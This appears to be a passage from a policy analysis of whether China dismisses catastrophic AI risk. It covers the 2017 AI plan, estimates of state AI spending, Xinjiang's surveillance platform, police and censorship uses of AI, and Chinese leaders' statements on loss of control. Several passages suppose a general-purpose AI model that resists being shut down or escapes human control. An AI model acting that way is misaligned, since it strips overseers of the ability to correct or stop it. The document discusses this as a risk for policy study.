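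Bresnick suggests that China and the United States discuss standards for testing military AI and limits on its role in nuclear command. If the PLA described its testing methods in such talks, foreign experts could judge whether the methods made sense, even if they couldn't confirm that the PLA followed them.

All of this would be better evidence about weapons than about loss of control more broadly. An army that is careful with its drones can still be careless with a general-purpose model that can resist being shut down. The best early sign of how the PLA views that broader risk may be whether its researchers start writing about uncontrolled AI, as Chinese civilian experts and Xi have begun to do.

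## What did the state's AI investment targets commit China to?

In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan's targets, which run as high as 10 trillion yuan, are for the size of an industry and don't commit the government to spending that amount. How much the Chinese state itself spends on AI is hard to determine.

### A target for an industry, not a budget

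The State Council set goals for three stages. China would keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and lead in AI generally by 2030. Each stage also has two targets in yuan, which are listed in the table and come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
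| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | In step with the advanced countries |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | World-leading in some areas |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | The primary AI innovation centre |

The core industry is, roughly, the companies that make AI products. Related industries are the much larger group of businesses that AI is expected to stimulate. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) described the core target for 2030 as annual revenue, which Ma (2017), in *Plan to put China in AI industry vanguard*, converted to $147.9 billion. A target for the industry's revenue doesn't commit the government to spend that amount.

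The State Council gives no total in the section on funding. It wants financial support "guided by the financial administration and dominated by the market". The government would pay for basic research, shared technology and demonstration projects, offer tax breaks to small companies, and use its own money to attract private investors. Companies would choose which technologies to pursue.

China seems to have passed its 2030 target of a trillion yuan for the core AI industry five years early. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reports an estimate by a research institute under the industry ministry that the industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40 percent in a year. The ministry has an interest in reporting success, and a looser definition of AI would also raise the total. But if the figure is even roughly right, officials don't need to skip safety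 tests to meet the 2030 target. The aim of leading the world is different, because it depends on what the Americans do and has no fixed number that officials could reach and then relax.

### What the plan asks for on safety

The State Council also wrote more about risk than the plan's reputation suggests. Near the start, it warned that AI may disrupt employment, the law, privacy and international relations. It promised to "minimize risk, and ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI".

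The State Council wanted China to have the beginnings of AI laws and "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. It wanted officials to build platforms for testing and certifying AI systems, make designers accountable, and prepare for emergencies. It also wanted them to evaluate each system's risk, uncertainty and interpretability (whether people can work out why it does what it does).

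The phrase closest to loss of control is "robot alienation", which appears in a list of problems that countries should study together. The Chinese word for alienation, 异化, can describe something people have made that becomes a power over them, so the drafters may have been thinking of runaway machines, but they didn't explain the phrase. They told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

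The missing discussion of catastrophe doesn't mean much, given the date. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese leaders at the time understood AI mainly through particular uses, such as face and speech recognition. Even a cautious government with that view of AI would have had little reason to write about machines escaping human control.

The promises the State Council did make are harder to judge. "Safe, reliable, and controllable" is easy to write, and a government indifferent to AI risk would probably have included it. A request to assess interpretability is less of a stock phrase. Chinese regulators also delivered some of what the plan asked for, including a set of ethical norms in 2021 and a system for examining public AI services, although China still has no comprehensive AI law.

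Still, the plan sets six targets in yuan but no comparable number for safety. Officials who already neglected goals harder to measure than growth had little reason to treat safety differently. The plan's safety passages are therefore slight evidence against the claim that China dismisses catastrophic AI risk, though the lack of a safety target is better evidence that growth came first.

### How a signal from Beijing turns into money

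The central government mostly announces a goal and leaves others to find the money. After the 2017 plan, provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies to attract companies. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that because the Party decides on promotions, ambitious local officials compete to advance whatever goals Beijing has set.

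Officials could also use government venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies. Governments in China had been setting up these funds since 2005, and Singer and Sheehan report that they created an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018. The funds were not specifically for AI, but the 2017 plan redirected the existing system towards it. That system reached inland provinces where private investors rarely went.

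*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) dates the growth of these funds from 2014, three years before the AI plan, and links it to a reform of China's Budget Law. So the boom began for reasons that had little to do with AI.

Carnegie also reports that China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38 percent. The plan cannot explain the investments made in the first half of 2017, because the State Council published it only on 20 July. The money came from private and foreign investors as well as the state. Leia Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, writes that deals involving foreign investors still made up 54.8 percent of the value of Chinese venture capital deals in 2018. Much of the surge probably came from ordinary investors chasing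 a fashionable technology.

Foreign investors have since pulled back, and by 2023 deals involving them accounted for only about a fifth of the total. State money has filled part of the gap, so government funds matter more to Chinese AI companies now than when the plan came out.

Local competition produces a lot of waste. Fu (2025) recounts in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* that the Party secretary of Guangxi, a province of little importance to Chinese AI, declared that the province "cannot be absent" from the industry. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that provinces copying one another would end up with overcapacity and bad debts. Wang cites roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered within two years.

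At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi complained that officials proposing projects always came up with the same few things, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should be developing them. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) reports that he also denounced officials who chase ambitious projects to win promotion and then avoid responsibility when the projects fail.

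Xi was complaining about waste, not danger. But an official who denies responsibility for a bankrupt data centre would probably try to do the same after an AI accident, which is a reason to expect mismanagement. Xi's complaint also makes it harder to believe that Beijing wants as much AI as possible as fast as possible.

### How much do guidance funds really invest?

Most of the large numbers in Western articles come from guidance funds, state-backed funds that are supposed to draw in private money. A central or local government pledges some of the capital and asks companies, banks and private investors for the rest. To attract them, the government typically gives up part of its profit if an investment succeeds and bears much of the loss if it fails.

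*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold 2019), a study for CSET, explains why the announced totals are misleading. By the end of 2018, more than a thousand guidance funds had targets totaling over $1.7 trillion but commitments for only about a third of that. A typical fund also spreads its spending over as long as ten years. The announced totals for military-civil fusion funds had the same weakness.

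To estimate how much went to AI in 2018, Acharya and Arnold identified 48 large funds that might plausibly invest in it, with combined targets of $628 billion. If these funds had raised a third of their targets, they had about $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that in a year, which would have been unusually fast, they spent about $40 billion across all technologies. Acharya and Arnold then assumed, again generously, that the funds gave AI about twice the share that other state programmes did. That left between $2 billion and $8 billion for AI businesses.

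Even $8 billion may be too high. Colvin and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in Washington, started from the total venture capital that Chinese AI companies received in 2018, which was about $6 billion from public and private investors combined. The guidance funds can't have supplied more than that. The two limits would be compatible only if the funds also bought shares in companies that venture capital databases don't count as AI.

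The money also didn't always go to anything dangerous or even advanced. Fund managers had little to gain from a risky start-up, so they often preferred established companies and industrial parks. In 2018 the city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion AI fund, and American commentators said Washington's spending on AI research compared poorly with it. Colvin and colleagues found that the fund seemed to be mostly for robotics, with 30 percent set aside for smart manufacturing. The announcement came with no annual budget and no obligation to pay for research.

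### Does the state spend tens of billions of dollars a year?

Drexel and Kelley wrote in 2023 that China invests tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. Others have made the same claim about the Chinese government alone, and Acharya and Arnold traced one popular version to a July 2018 speech by VeraLinn Jamieson, an American air force general. She estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She didn't say that the government would spend the money or that it was for research, and she didn't publish her method. Commentators nevertheless compared her $70 billion figure with the Pentagon's AI research budget.

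To get a better figure, Acharya and Arnold began with the finance ministry's accounts for 2018. These divide public research spending into broad categories and don't list AI separately, so the two researchers had to estimate AI's share of each category.

The figures for basic research come from grants by the National Natural Science Foundation, the largest funder. Grants matching search terms such as "machine learning" made up 3.1 percent of the grant money. Under the foundation's own categories, AI received 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included.

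Of the 594 applied research and development projects examined in the government's calls for proposals, only 22 counted as AI under a strict standard, while 85 did under a generous one that included robotics and "smart" systems.

Acharya and Arnold's estimate of military AI research spending was mostly guesswork. The ministry had left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. They treated all of it as military, assumed that about 60 percent was research, and applied an AI share similar to the civilian one.

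| Type of research, 2018 | Public spending | Share assumed for AI | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | 0.65–2 billion yuan |
| Applied and development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | 11–37 billion yuan |
| Military | Up to about 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | 1.8–19 billion yuan |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 billion yuan ($2.0–8.4 billion) |

Acharya and Arnold had very little confidence in the total and asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from it. Even for the low military figure, they assumed that all the unexplained spending was military, which they thought highly unlikely, so the real total could be a little under $2 billion. They were much more confident that it wasn't tens of billions. Even $20 billion would have been more than a fifth of all the public research money in the table, including the military's.

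Colvin and colleagues used a stricter definition of AI research, the one the US government applies to its own research budget. They counted only projects whose main subject was AI and found $138 million, a minimum drawn from a few civilian programmes. For the applied programmes that both teams studied, they put AI's share at 0.7 percent, while CSET's standards gave 3 to 13 percent, so the estimate changes at least fourfold depending on what counts as AI. The programmes with good data covered only about a tenth of China's civilian public research, and Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total.

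Both studies are old, and neither counts buying shares in companies as research. More recent work on government venture capital gives larger numbers. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studies China's government funds as a mixture of private venture capital and traditional state support for innovation. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the paper, puts the funds' total investment across all sectors at $912 billion over a decade. If a fifth of that went to AI companies, the state was investing about $18 billion a year in them, more than twice CSET's highest figure for guidance funds. This estimate also depends heavily on which companies count as AI companies.

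The claim was almost certainly wrong about state research in 2018. It may have been exaggerated, but not absurd, for all state money combined. If Drexel and Kelley meant investment by the whole country, they were probably about right. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites a forecast that technology and telecoms companies would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, about 180 billion more than the year before.

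### What changed by 2026

Companies now spend far more on AI than older estimates of state spending. Rhodium Group, a research firm, expected 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, roughly double the previous year's total, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, estimated the whole country's AI spending that year at about $220 billion, including the cost of training and running models.

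Neither figure is a state budget. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* concludes that government-led AI funding is probably higher in China than in the United States, but private investment is far lower.

Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, told a press conference that China had also set up a national AI industry fund of 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8.6 billion. This is a large sum for start-ups but only about 6 percent of what Rhodium expected the 13 companies to spend in one year, and the fund will presumably invest it over several years.

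China may be planning a much larger investment. In June 2026 the Russian trade site MForum.ru reported that China intended to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in data centres over five years (*Китай готов вложить в ИИ еще $295 млрд в ближайшие 5 лет*). The state would pay for them with long-term government bonds and other public funds, state telecoms companies would run them, and Huawei would supply most of the technology. That would come to about $59 billion a year, so the old claim about tens of billions would be true of the state alone. But this is a second-hand report of a plan, and Chinese governments have often announced more than they spent.

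### Spreading AI or racing to build general AI?

What the investment funds matters for catastrophic risk. Loss of control is mainly a concern with the most capable systems, especially general AI, meaning AI that could match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Using AI to find cracks in a steelworks' products does not bring general AI closer.

Since 2024 Beijing's main AI campaign, AI Plus, has aimed to put AI into factories, hospitals, public services and the rest of the economy. Singer and Sheehan described it in July 2025 as a "policy meme", a slogan that helps people across the system gather resources without setting exact tasks for any ministry. Liaoning province responded with its own target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027.

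That August, the State Council made the campaign more specific by setting targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 for the use of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. Sales of phones with AI features presumably help meet them. The Ukrainian news site ITnews describes the targets as AI's penetration of the economy, which could be misread as the share of the economy that AI would take over. Officials told a conference covered by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that more than 30 percent of large industrial companies were using AI by December 2026.

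ITnews also reports that AI Plus is at the centre of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), which mentions AI more than 50 times. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reports a speech from a few months earlier in which Wu Dong, chief engineer of the CAC, listed the priorities for the period as basic research, breakthroughs in key technologies, industrial growth and practical uses. He also said that innovation must advance together with responsibility.

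Most uses of AI carry no risk of human extinction, so the adoption targets are almost worthless as evidence that China dismisses catastrophic AI risk. The targets might still make an accident more likely, because officials under pressure to raise adoption could install AI agents in power grids or hospitals before anyone knows how the agents fail.

But China is also trying to develop new technology, not only spread what exists. Wu's list included basic research, and the industry ministry wants more work on brain-inspired AI and on "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Fu describes Song-Chun Zhu, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, as the director of a state-backed programme to build it. The proposed data centres could serve either purpose, since the same chips can be used to train a frontier model or run a chatbot for hotel guests.

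Some officials also doubt that today's models are close to general AI. Sun Weimin, another chief engineer at the CAC, thinks large models are oversold and still far from being useful production tools. This fits Kyle Chan's view that policymakers think uncontrollable AI is still a long way off. Such a belief would be a form of dismissal, though better models could change it.

At least one senior official has supported general AI and warned about it in the same speech. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the China Development Forum in Beijing. His ministry had led the 2017 plan. He wanted China to explore several routes to general AI, and he wanted countries to keep AI under human control at all times. Most of the risks he listed were familiar ones, such as false information, privacy and emotional dependence, but he also said that AI might surpass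 humans in some fields and threaten humanity's common interests.

### Public money for safety research

None of these spending estimates separates safety research from other work on AI. CSET's search would probably have included grants for making neural networks easier to interpret along with grants for making them more powerful. Colvin and colleagues' definition of AI includes research on how attackers might exploit flaws in a system's goals, but they didn't report how much of it they found. The totals could therefore include generous funding for safety or almost none.

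Singer and Sheehan describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in early 2025, as credibly claiming strong government support, but they don't report its budget. Government support can mean anything from a well-equipped laboratory to official recognition without funding, so we can't infer much about funding from the association's existence.

This is a serious gap, because safety funding would be much better evidence than the totals people usually quote. A state that feared AI might build as many data centres as one that didn't, but it would have much more reason to fund research on how to stop a system that resists being switched off. Such research costs little next to 2 trillion yuan of data centres, so a government that had merely ranked safety below growth could easily afford it. A government that funded none would look much more like one that didn't believe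 in the danger.

The visible spending fits a government that takes AI risk seriously but puts catching up first better than it fits one that dismisses the risk. China's leaders set numerical targets and deadlines for the growth and use of AI, but mostly use general language about its safety. However, a government that had added the safety language for appearances could have produced the same documents. A dedicated budget for research on controlling advanced AI, renewed each year and growing along with the data centres, would help to show whether the concern is sincere.

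## What does AI surveillance reveal about Beijing's attitude to risk?

The slogan, military-civil fusion and the investment targets mostly concern what China wants from AI, whereas surveillance is something the state has already done with it. In Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, police used software to help choose whom to investigate and detain. Whether this suggests that the government doesn't worry about AI's other dangers depends on how the surveillance worked and what kind of harm it did.

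### Cameras in the cities and the countryside

The Party watched people closely long before it had AI. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how the Party used work units, residence registration and secret personal files, and how these methods weakened after 1979, when people began moving around the country for work. Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, started a national project to connect police databases.

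Two camera programmes followed. Skynet (天网) began in the mid-2000s and mainly covers cities. From about 2015 Sharp Eyes (雪亮工程), named after a Mao-era saying that the masses have sharp eyes, extended the cameras to villages and small towns. In some places residents could watch the footage on their televisions. Much of this is ordinary video, which becomes AI surveillance when police add software that can pick out a face or a number plate without anyone watching.

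Police did add such software, sometimes on a huge scale. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang, in the north-east, ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) repeats a story from the police ministry's newspaper about the eastern city of Hangzhou, where a system recognised a fugitive on the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. A ministry newspaper has good reason to print successes, so the story shows that the system could work this quickly, but not how often it did.

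### How the Xinjiang platform worked

Police in Xinjiang used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, supplied by a subsidiary of CETC, the state electronics company that also sells to the PLA. In 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used to connect to the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. Human Rights Watch published the results in 2019.

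Officials entered some of the data by hand during home visits, at street checks and inside the "political education" camps where the government held Uyghurs and other Muslims. They recorded a person's height, blood type, political affiliation and car, and linked all of it to the person's national identity number. Other data came from cameras, checkpoints, electricity use, package deliveries and "wifi sniffers", devices that log the phones and computers near them.

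The platform then flagged people whose behavior the authorities considered abnormal, such as using a phone registered to another person, using more electricity than usual, or leaving their registered area without permission. The app listed 36 "person types" for special attention and treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Other warning signs included donating to a mosque and often avoiding the front door.

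A flag could send an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer questioned the person or their relatives, sometimes searched a phone, filled in a form, and recorded whether the person still seemed suspicious. The authorities sent some of these people to the camps without a lawyer, for behaviour that wasn't a crime under Chinese law. They confined others to their homes or stopped them leaving the area. The camps held up to one million people, according to credible estimates.

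The platform may not have been very advanced, despite the damage it did. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to somebody else. The researchers couldn't examine the central system, so it may have done more than the app revealed. Officers could record that a missing person had left Xinjiang, which suggested to the researchers that the platform wasn't connected to police systems elsewhere. A connected national system should already have had that information.

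Ryan and colleagues write that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk and misidentified others, although the authorities claimed that their systems targeted terrorists "with precision". They also write that police had orders to follow the platform unquestioningly. This bears more directly on loss of control than the number of cameras does, because police could have corrected the platform but their superiors told them not to. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and the authorities sometimes detained officials they thought disloyal, so few would have wanted to challenge it.

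### The social credit score that doesn't exist

China's social credit system is a loose collection of blacklists, company records and local experiments. The government does not give every citizen a single national score that it adjusts according to behaviour, though Western articles have often described one. The best-known list comes from the courts and names people who refuse to obey judgments, for example by not paying a debt. People on it can't buy plane tickets or travel on high-speed trains. Some cities have tried giving residents points, and an affiliate of Alibaba ran a private score that many foreigners mistook for the government's. Little of this needs AI, since a clerk with a database could do most of it.

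Anyone who believes the exaggeration that a single all-seeing AI system already runs China will also overestimate how much power its leaders have been willing to give machines. Xinjiang isn't typical of China. Human Rights Watch considers the region's surveillance systems similar in basic design to those that police are building across the country, but says Xinjiang has gone furthest in using them.

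### Do police buy AI to stop protests?

Economists have studied police purchases in the rest of the country. Beraja and colleagues combined 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts and of the software registered by 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies. Police and other public security bodies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with these companies.

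The economists compared unrest in each prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) with police purchases in the next quarter. They allowed for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Something else, such as a change in the local economy, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases of facial recognition, so the economists looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The estimate then rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. However, it depends on how their method randomly divides the data, and half of the results from 100 different divisions were below about 0.24. Police seem to buy more facial recognition because of unrest,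 but it isn't clear how much more.

The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest in weather that tends to bring people out to protest. Where police had already bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller, and the reduction was about half for facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies didn't either, which suggests that police use mattered rather than a local government's general interest in technology. The one-quarter figure is less certain than the others because, in the simplest version of the analysis, it passes only a lenient test of statistical significance.

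The companies gained as well. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of almost 49 percent. Some of the extra products were for ordinary businesses. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. An earlier paper by three of the four economists suggests one reason is that government contracts give companies access to data they can reuse in commercial products.

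Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Their main analysis excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's police AI contracts, so it is better evidence about ordinary Chinese cities than about Xinjiang.

When Beijing closed tutoring companies or delayed chatbots, it gave up some growth for the sake of control. Buying facial recognition brought it both growth and control, so these purchases don't show which it would sacrifice for the other. They do give the Party another reason to want a strong AI industry, but face-matching software is very different from the general-purpose systems that researchers fear could escape control.

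### Language models for police and censors

Chinese police and prisons have since begun using more general systems. Ryan and colleagues, at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek's models to their systems. One in Gansu province said its platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. The prison authority in Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners from their communications, family backgrounds and risk reports, and to predict their behaviour.

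In Shanghai, a system built by the speech recognition company iFlytek advises prosecutors and judges on whether to arrest a suspect or suspend a sentence. Two academics who had access to it found that it used more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors gave defendants its recommendation without telling them how accurate it was. China's highest court says that AI may only assist and will never make rulings. That is a form of human control, though a weak one if the judge is under pressure to convict and the defence can't examine the software.

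This is also easy to exaggerate. In the months after DeepSeek's success, local officials had good reason to announce that they were using it, and an announcement doesn't show that the model does anything important. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in city surveillance is still at an early stage.

AI is more established in censorship, where it scans posts and deletes forbidden ones within seconds. Companies still hire people to make the political judgements that software gets wrong. The state is also funding models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, because commercial models handle these languages poorly and companies see little profit in fixing this.

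Chatbots also censor their own answers. Ryan and colleagues showed several models photographs of subjects such as the 2019 Hong Kong protests and asked what the images meant. The Chinese models refused to answer or left out sensitive details more often than the American ones. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, found that the censorship seemed to be tightening.

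Engineers who train Chinese models have anonymously compared keeping a chatbot politically obedient to a game of "Whac-a-Mole", because users keep finding new euphemisms. The national standard allows some errors. To pass, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and fewer than 5 percent of those it should answer. So Chinese regulators have direct experience of AI that doesn't reliably follow instructions.

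### From repression to indifference

According to the argument that surveillance shows Beijing dismisses catastrophic AI risk, a government that deliberately uses AI to harm its own citizens, as China's does, places little value on people's lives and freedom. An AI catastrophe would be terrible mainly because of what it would do to people, so by this argument Beijing won't care much about preventing one.

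The evidence of deliberate harm is strong, at least in Xinjiang. Drexel and Kelley write in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* that Beijing's use of AI against the Uyghurs "already amounts to a catastrophe". The leadership also seems to value its own security far above the freedom of anyone it suspects.

The argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI catastrophe would endanger China's rulers too. A pathogen terrorists designed with AI would threaten Party officials along with everyone else. An AI system that nobody could correct would take power away from whoever held it, which in China is the Party. Even a leader who cared only about staying in power would have good reason to prevent both.

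A state using AI to abuse people is a different harm from a state losing control of its AI. When the Xinjiang platform helped police detain a woman for using WhatsApp, it worked roughly as the government wanted. Uyghurs who had no way to correct their government suffered a great wrong, but the government hadn't lost control of its software.

The Party's behaviour fits this distinction. Singer and Sheehan describe how, in the late 2010s, the state was installing AI surveillance widely while the Party was starting to worry about the recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that it later regulated. It welcomed AI that helped the police but was nervous about AI that might help people ignore the official news. Because these worries were about propaganda, they show that the Party can fear AI it doesn't control, but not that it had thought about machines escaping human control altogether.

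The surveillance in Xinjiang may be strong evidence of cruelty, but it is very weak evidence that Beijing dismisses catastrophic AI risk. A government that feared losing control of AI would have been about as likely to install the cameras and checkpoints as one that did not.

### What a controlling government might neglect

But self-interest is a limited safeguard. A regime that fears only threats to itself might neglect a catastrophe it expects to happen to someone else. If a Chinese company's model could help terrorists attack a distant country, the Party might see a diplomatic problem rather than a reason to delay the release. This limit matters less for a system that escapes control, since China's leaders could hardly expect to be safe from it.

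Leaders who are used to obedience might also overestimate their ability to control AI. The authorities in Xinjiang advertised the precision of a system that was misidentifying people. If the same officials ran a far more capable system, they might be slow to notice a serious fault or afraid to report it.

Chinese officials could probably hide a fault in a police AI system. Human Rights Watch notes that the police ministry answers only to the Party and doesn't have to disclose its surveillance to any other government agency. China has no independent courts or free press to expose mistakes. The Party has concealed other kinds of disaster, and an AI accident inside a police system would be easier to conceal than most. Such concealment is better evidence that Beijing mismanages AI risk than that it dismisses it, because officials who hide a failure may understand how dangerous it is.

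The Party also regards as security many things that other people would consider harmful. Ryan and colleagues go further and argue that AI safety in China means political control. In the sample questions for testing chatbots, even asking how to plan a peaceful demonstration counts as a violation of socialist values. A government could be sincerely committed to its own idea of AI safety and still be badly prepared for a catastrophe.

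The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* criticizes a common definition of AI safety for leaving out the protection of society from governments. There is a good case for adding it, because people in Xinjiang needed that protection far more urgently than protection from a machine that escapes control. But whether China fears losing control of AI would still be a separate question.

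Ryan and colleagues also argue that AI does harm in democracies mostly through neglect, whereas in China the harm is "engineered by design". If they are right, China's government deserves more blame than democratic governments do. But deliberate repression is a different fault from carelessness, which is much more likely to cause an AI accident.

### Which limits does the state accept?

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly with the police ministry, protects people from ordinary misuse of facial recognition, which the Party would have little reason to do if it cared only about threats to itself. Since 1 June 2025, organisations have had to assess the risks before they use the technology. If they rely on a person's consent, they must get it separately and without pressure, and a parent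 or guardian must give it for children under 14. They generally can't make facial recognition the only way to prove one's identity when another method would work. Nobody may install it in hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms or toilets, and any organisation that stores 100,000 people's faces must register with the regulator.

These limits mainly restrict companies. The rules allow facial recognition in public places if it is necessary for public security, which is the usual justification for police cameras. Other laws and regulations can override the duties to inform people, keep their data on the device and offer an alternative to facial recognition. The police ministry helps enforce the rules, so it would have to restrain its own use of the technology.

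Regulators took nearly two years to finish the face recognition rules. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) says they changed the 2023 draft partly to avoid "excessive regulatory restraints" on the technology. They also completely exempted research and algorithm training, much as the 2023 chatbot rules exempt development work that doesn't reach the public.

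A hidden camera in a hotel room doesn't threaten the regime, except perhaps by angering the public, so the ban is slight evidence that Beijing will restrict AI for the sake of ordinary people, at least when the restrictions fall on companies. The state is much less willing to limit its own police or researchers. That reluctance is more worrying for catastrophic risk than the cameras are, because the most dangerous AI systems would probably come from a laboratory, and the state might want them for itself.

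## What did China say and do about loss of control in the same years?

Between 2021 and 2026, warnings that people might lose control of AI moved up the Chinese hierarchy, from a scientist's research paper to a speech by Xi Jinping. These warnings are better evidence of what Chinese leaders believe than a slogan about development or a contract for facial recognition software. But nearly all of them are only statements, and China has been slower to make its companies address the danger.

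### Xi and the Central Committee

Xi made his clearest statement about loss of control on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he told governments to make oversight of AI "precise and effective, and constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control".

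Safety was the second of his four main points. The first was that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to develop AI, and he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". Much of the rest was an offer to developing countries, including 5,000 training places and a weather warning system for 30 of them. He didn't say what losing control of AI would look like or that it might kill anyone.

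This was Xi's first known use of "loss of control" (失控) about AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. He had used the term in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. Unlike the older demand that AI be "controllable", a warning about loss of control is hard to read as a call for political control or for independence from foreign suppliers.

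Arcesati also noted that Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones. Inherent risks presumably come from the AI system itself rather than from how people use it, so Xi may be worried that systems will behave unpredictably. She doubts that he means what AI safety researchers abroad call alignment, which is getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal described a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power as they come to rely on machines.

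The Central Committee's Third Plenum decision of July 2024, which listed AI safety alongside public hazards such as natural disasters and unsafe food, has more formal authority than a speech. But the Party explained the clause on AI in two different ways. According to Sheehan, an official guide to the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and international relations, but not its extreme risks. An article in the *People's Daily* came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. It called for "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large general-purpose models controllable. The leadership may not have settled on a meaning, or different offices may have chosen the one they preferred.

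Other top leaders had spoken about AI risk before Xi's speech, usually to foreigners. At the same Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said that balancing development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society" (Taipei Times, 2025). The remark was mild, but Li plainly didn't think the slogan about failing to develop had settled the question.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was blunter at Davos in January 2025. He warned that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of Chinese statements. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so it has a reason to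 select encouraging quotations and omit others.

### Regulators, the security service and the Party press

The technical committee under the CAC published a revised version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The committee added a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, mentioned risks that threaten human survival, and warned that people could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also expanded the 2024 passage about AI competing with people for control when it could easily have dropped it, which suggests that officials didn't think these dangers were fantasies. The framework still isn't binding.

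A more surprising warning came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, he published an article arguing that runaway AI could threaten the Party's control of China. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, 2026). This is the nearest thing to public evidence of what the leadership says in private, but it comes from one anonymous official in a rival government whose members disagreed about whether to negotiate.

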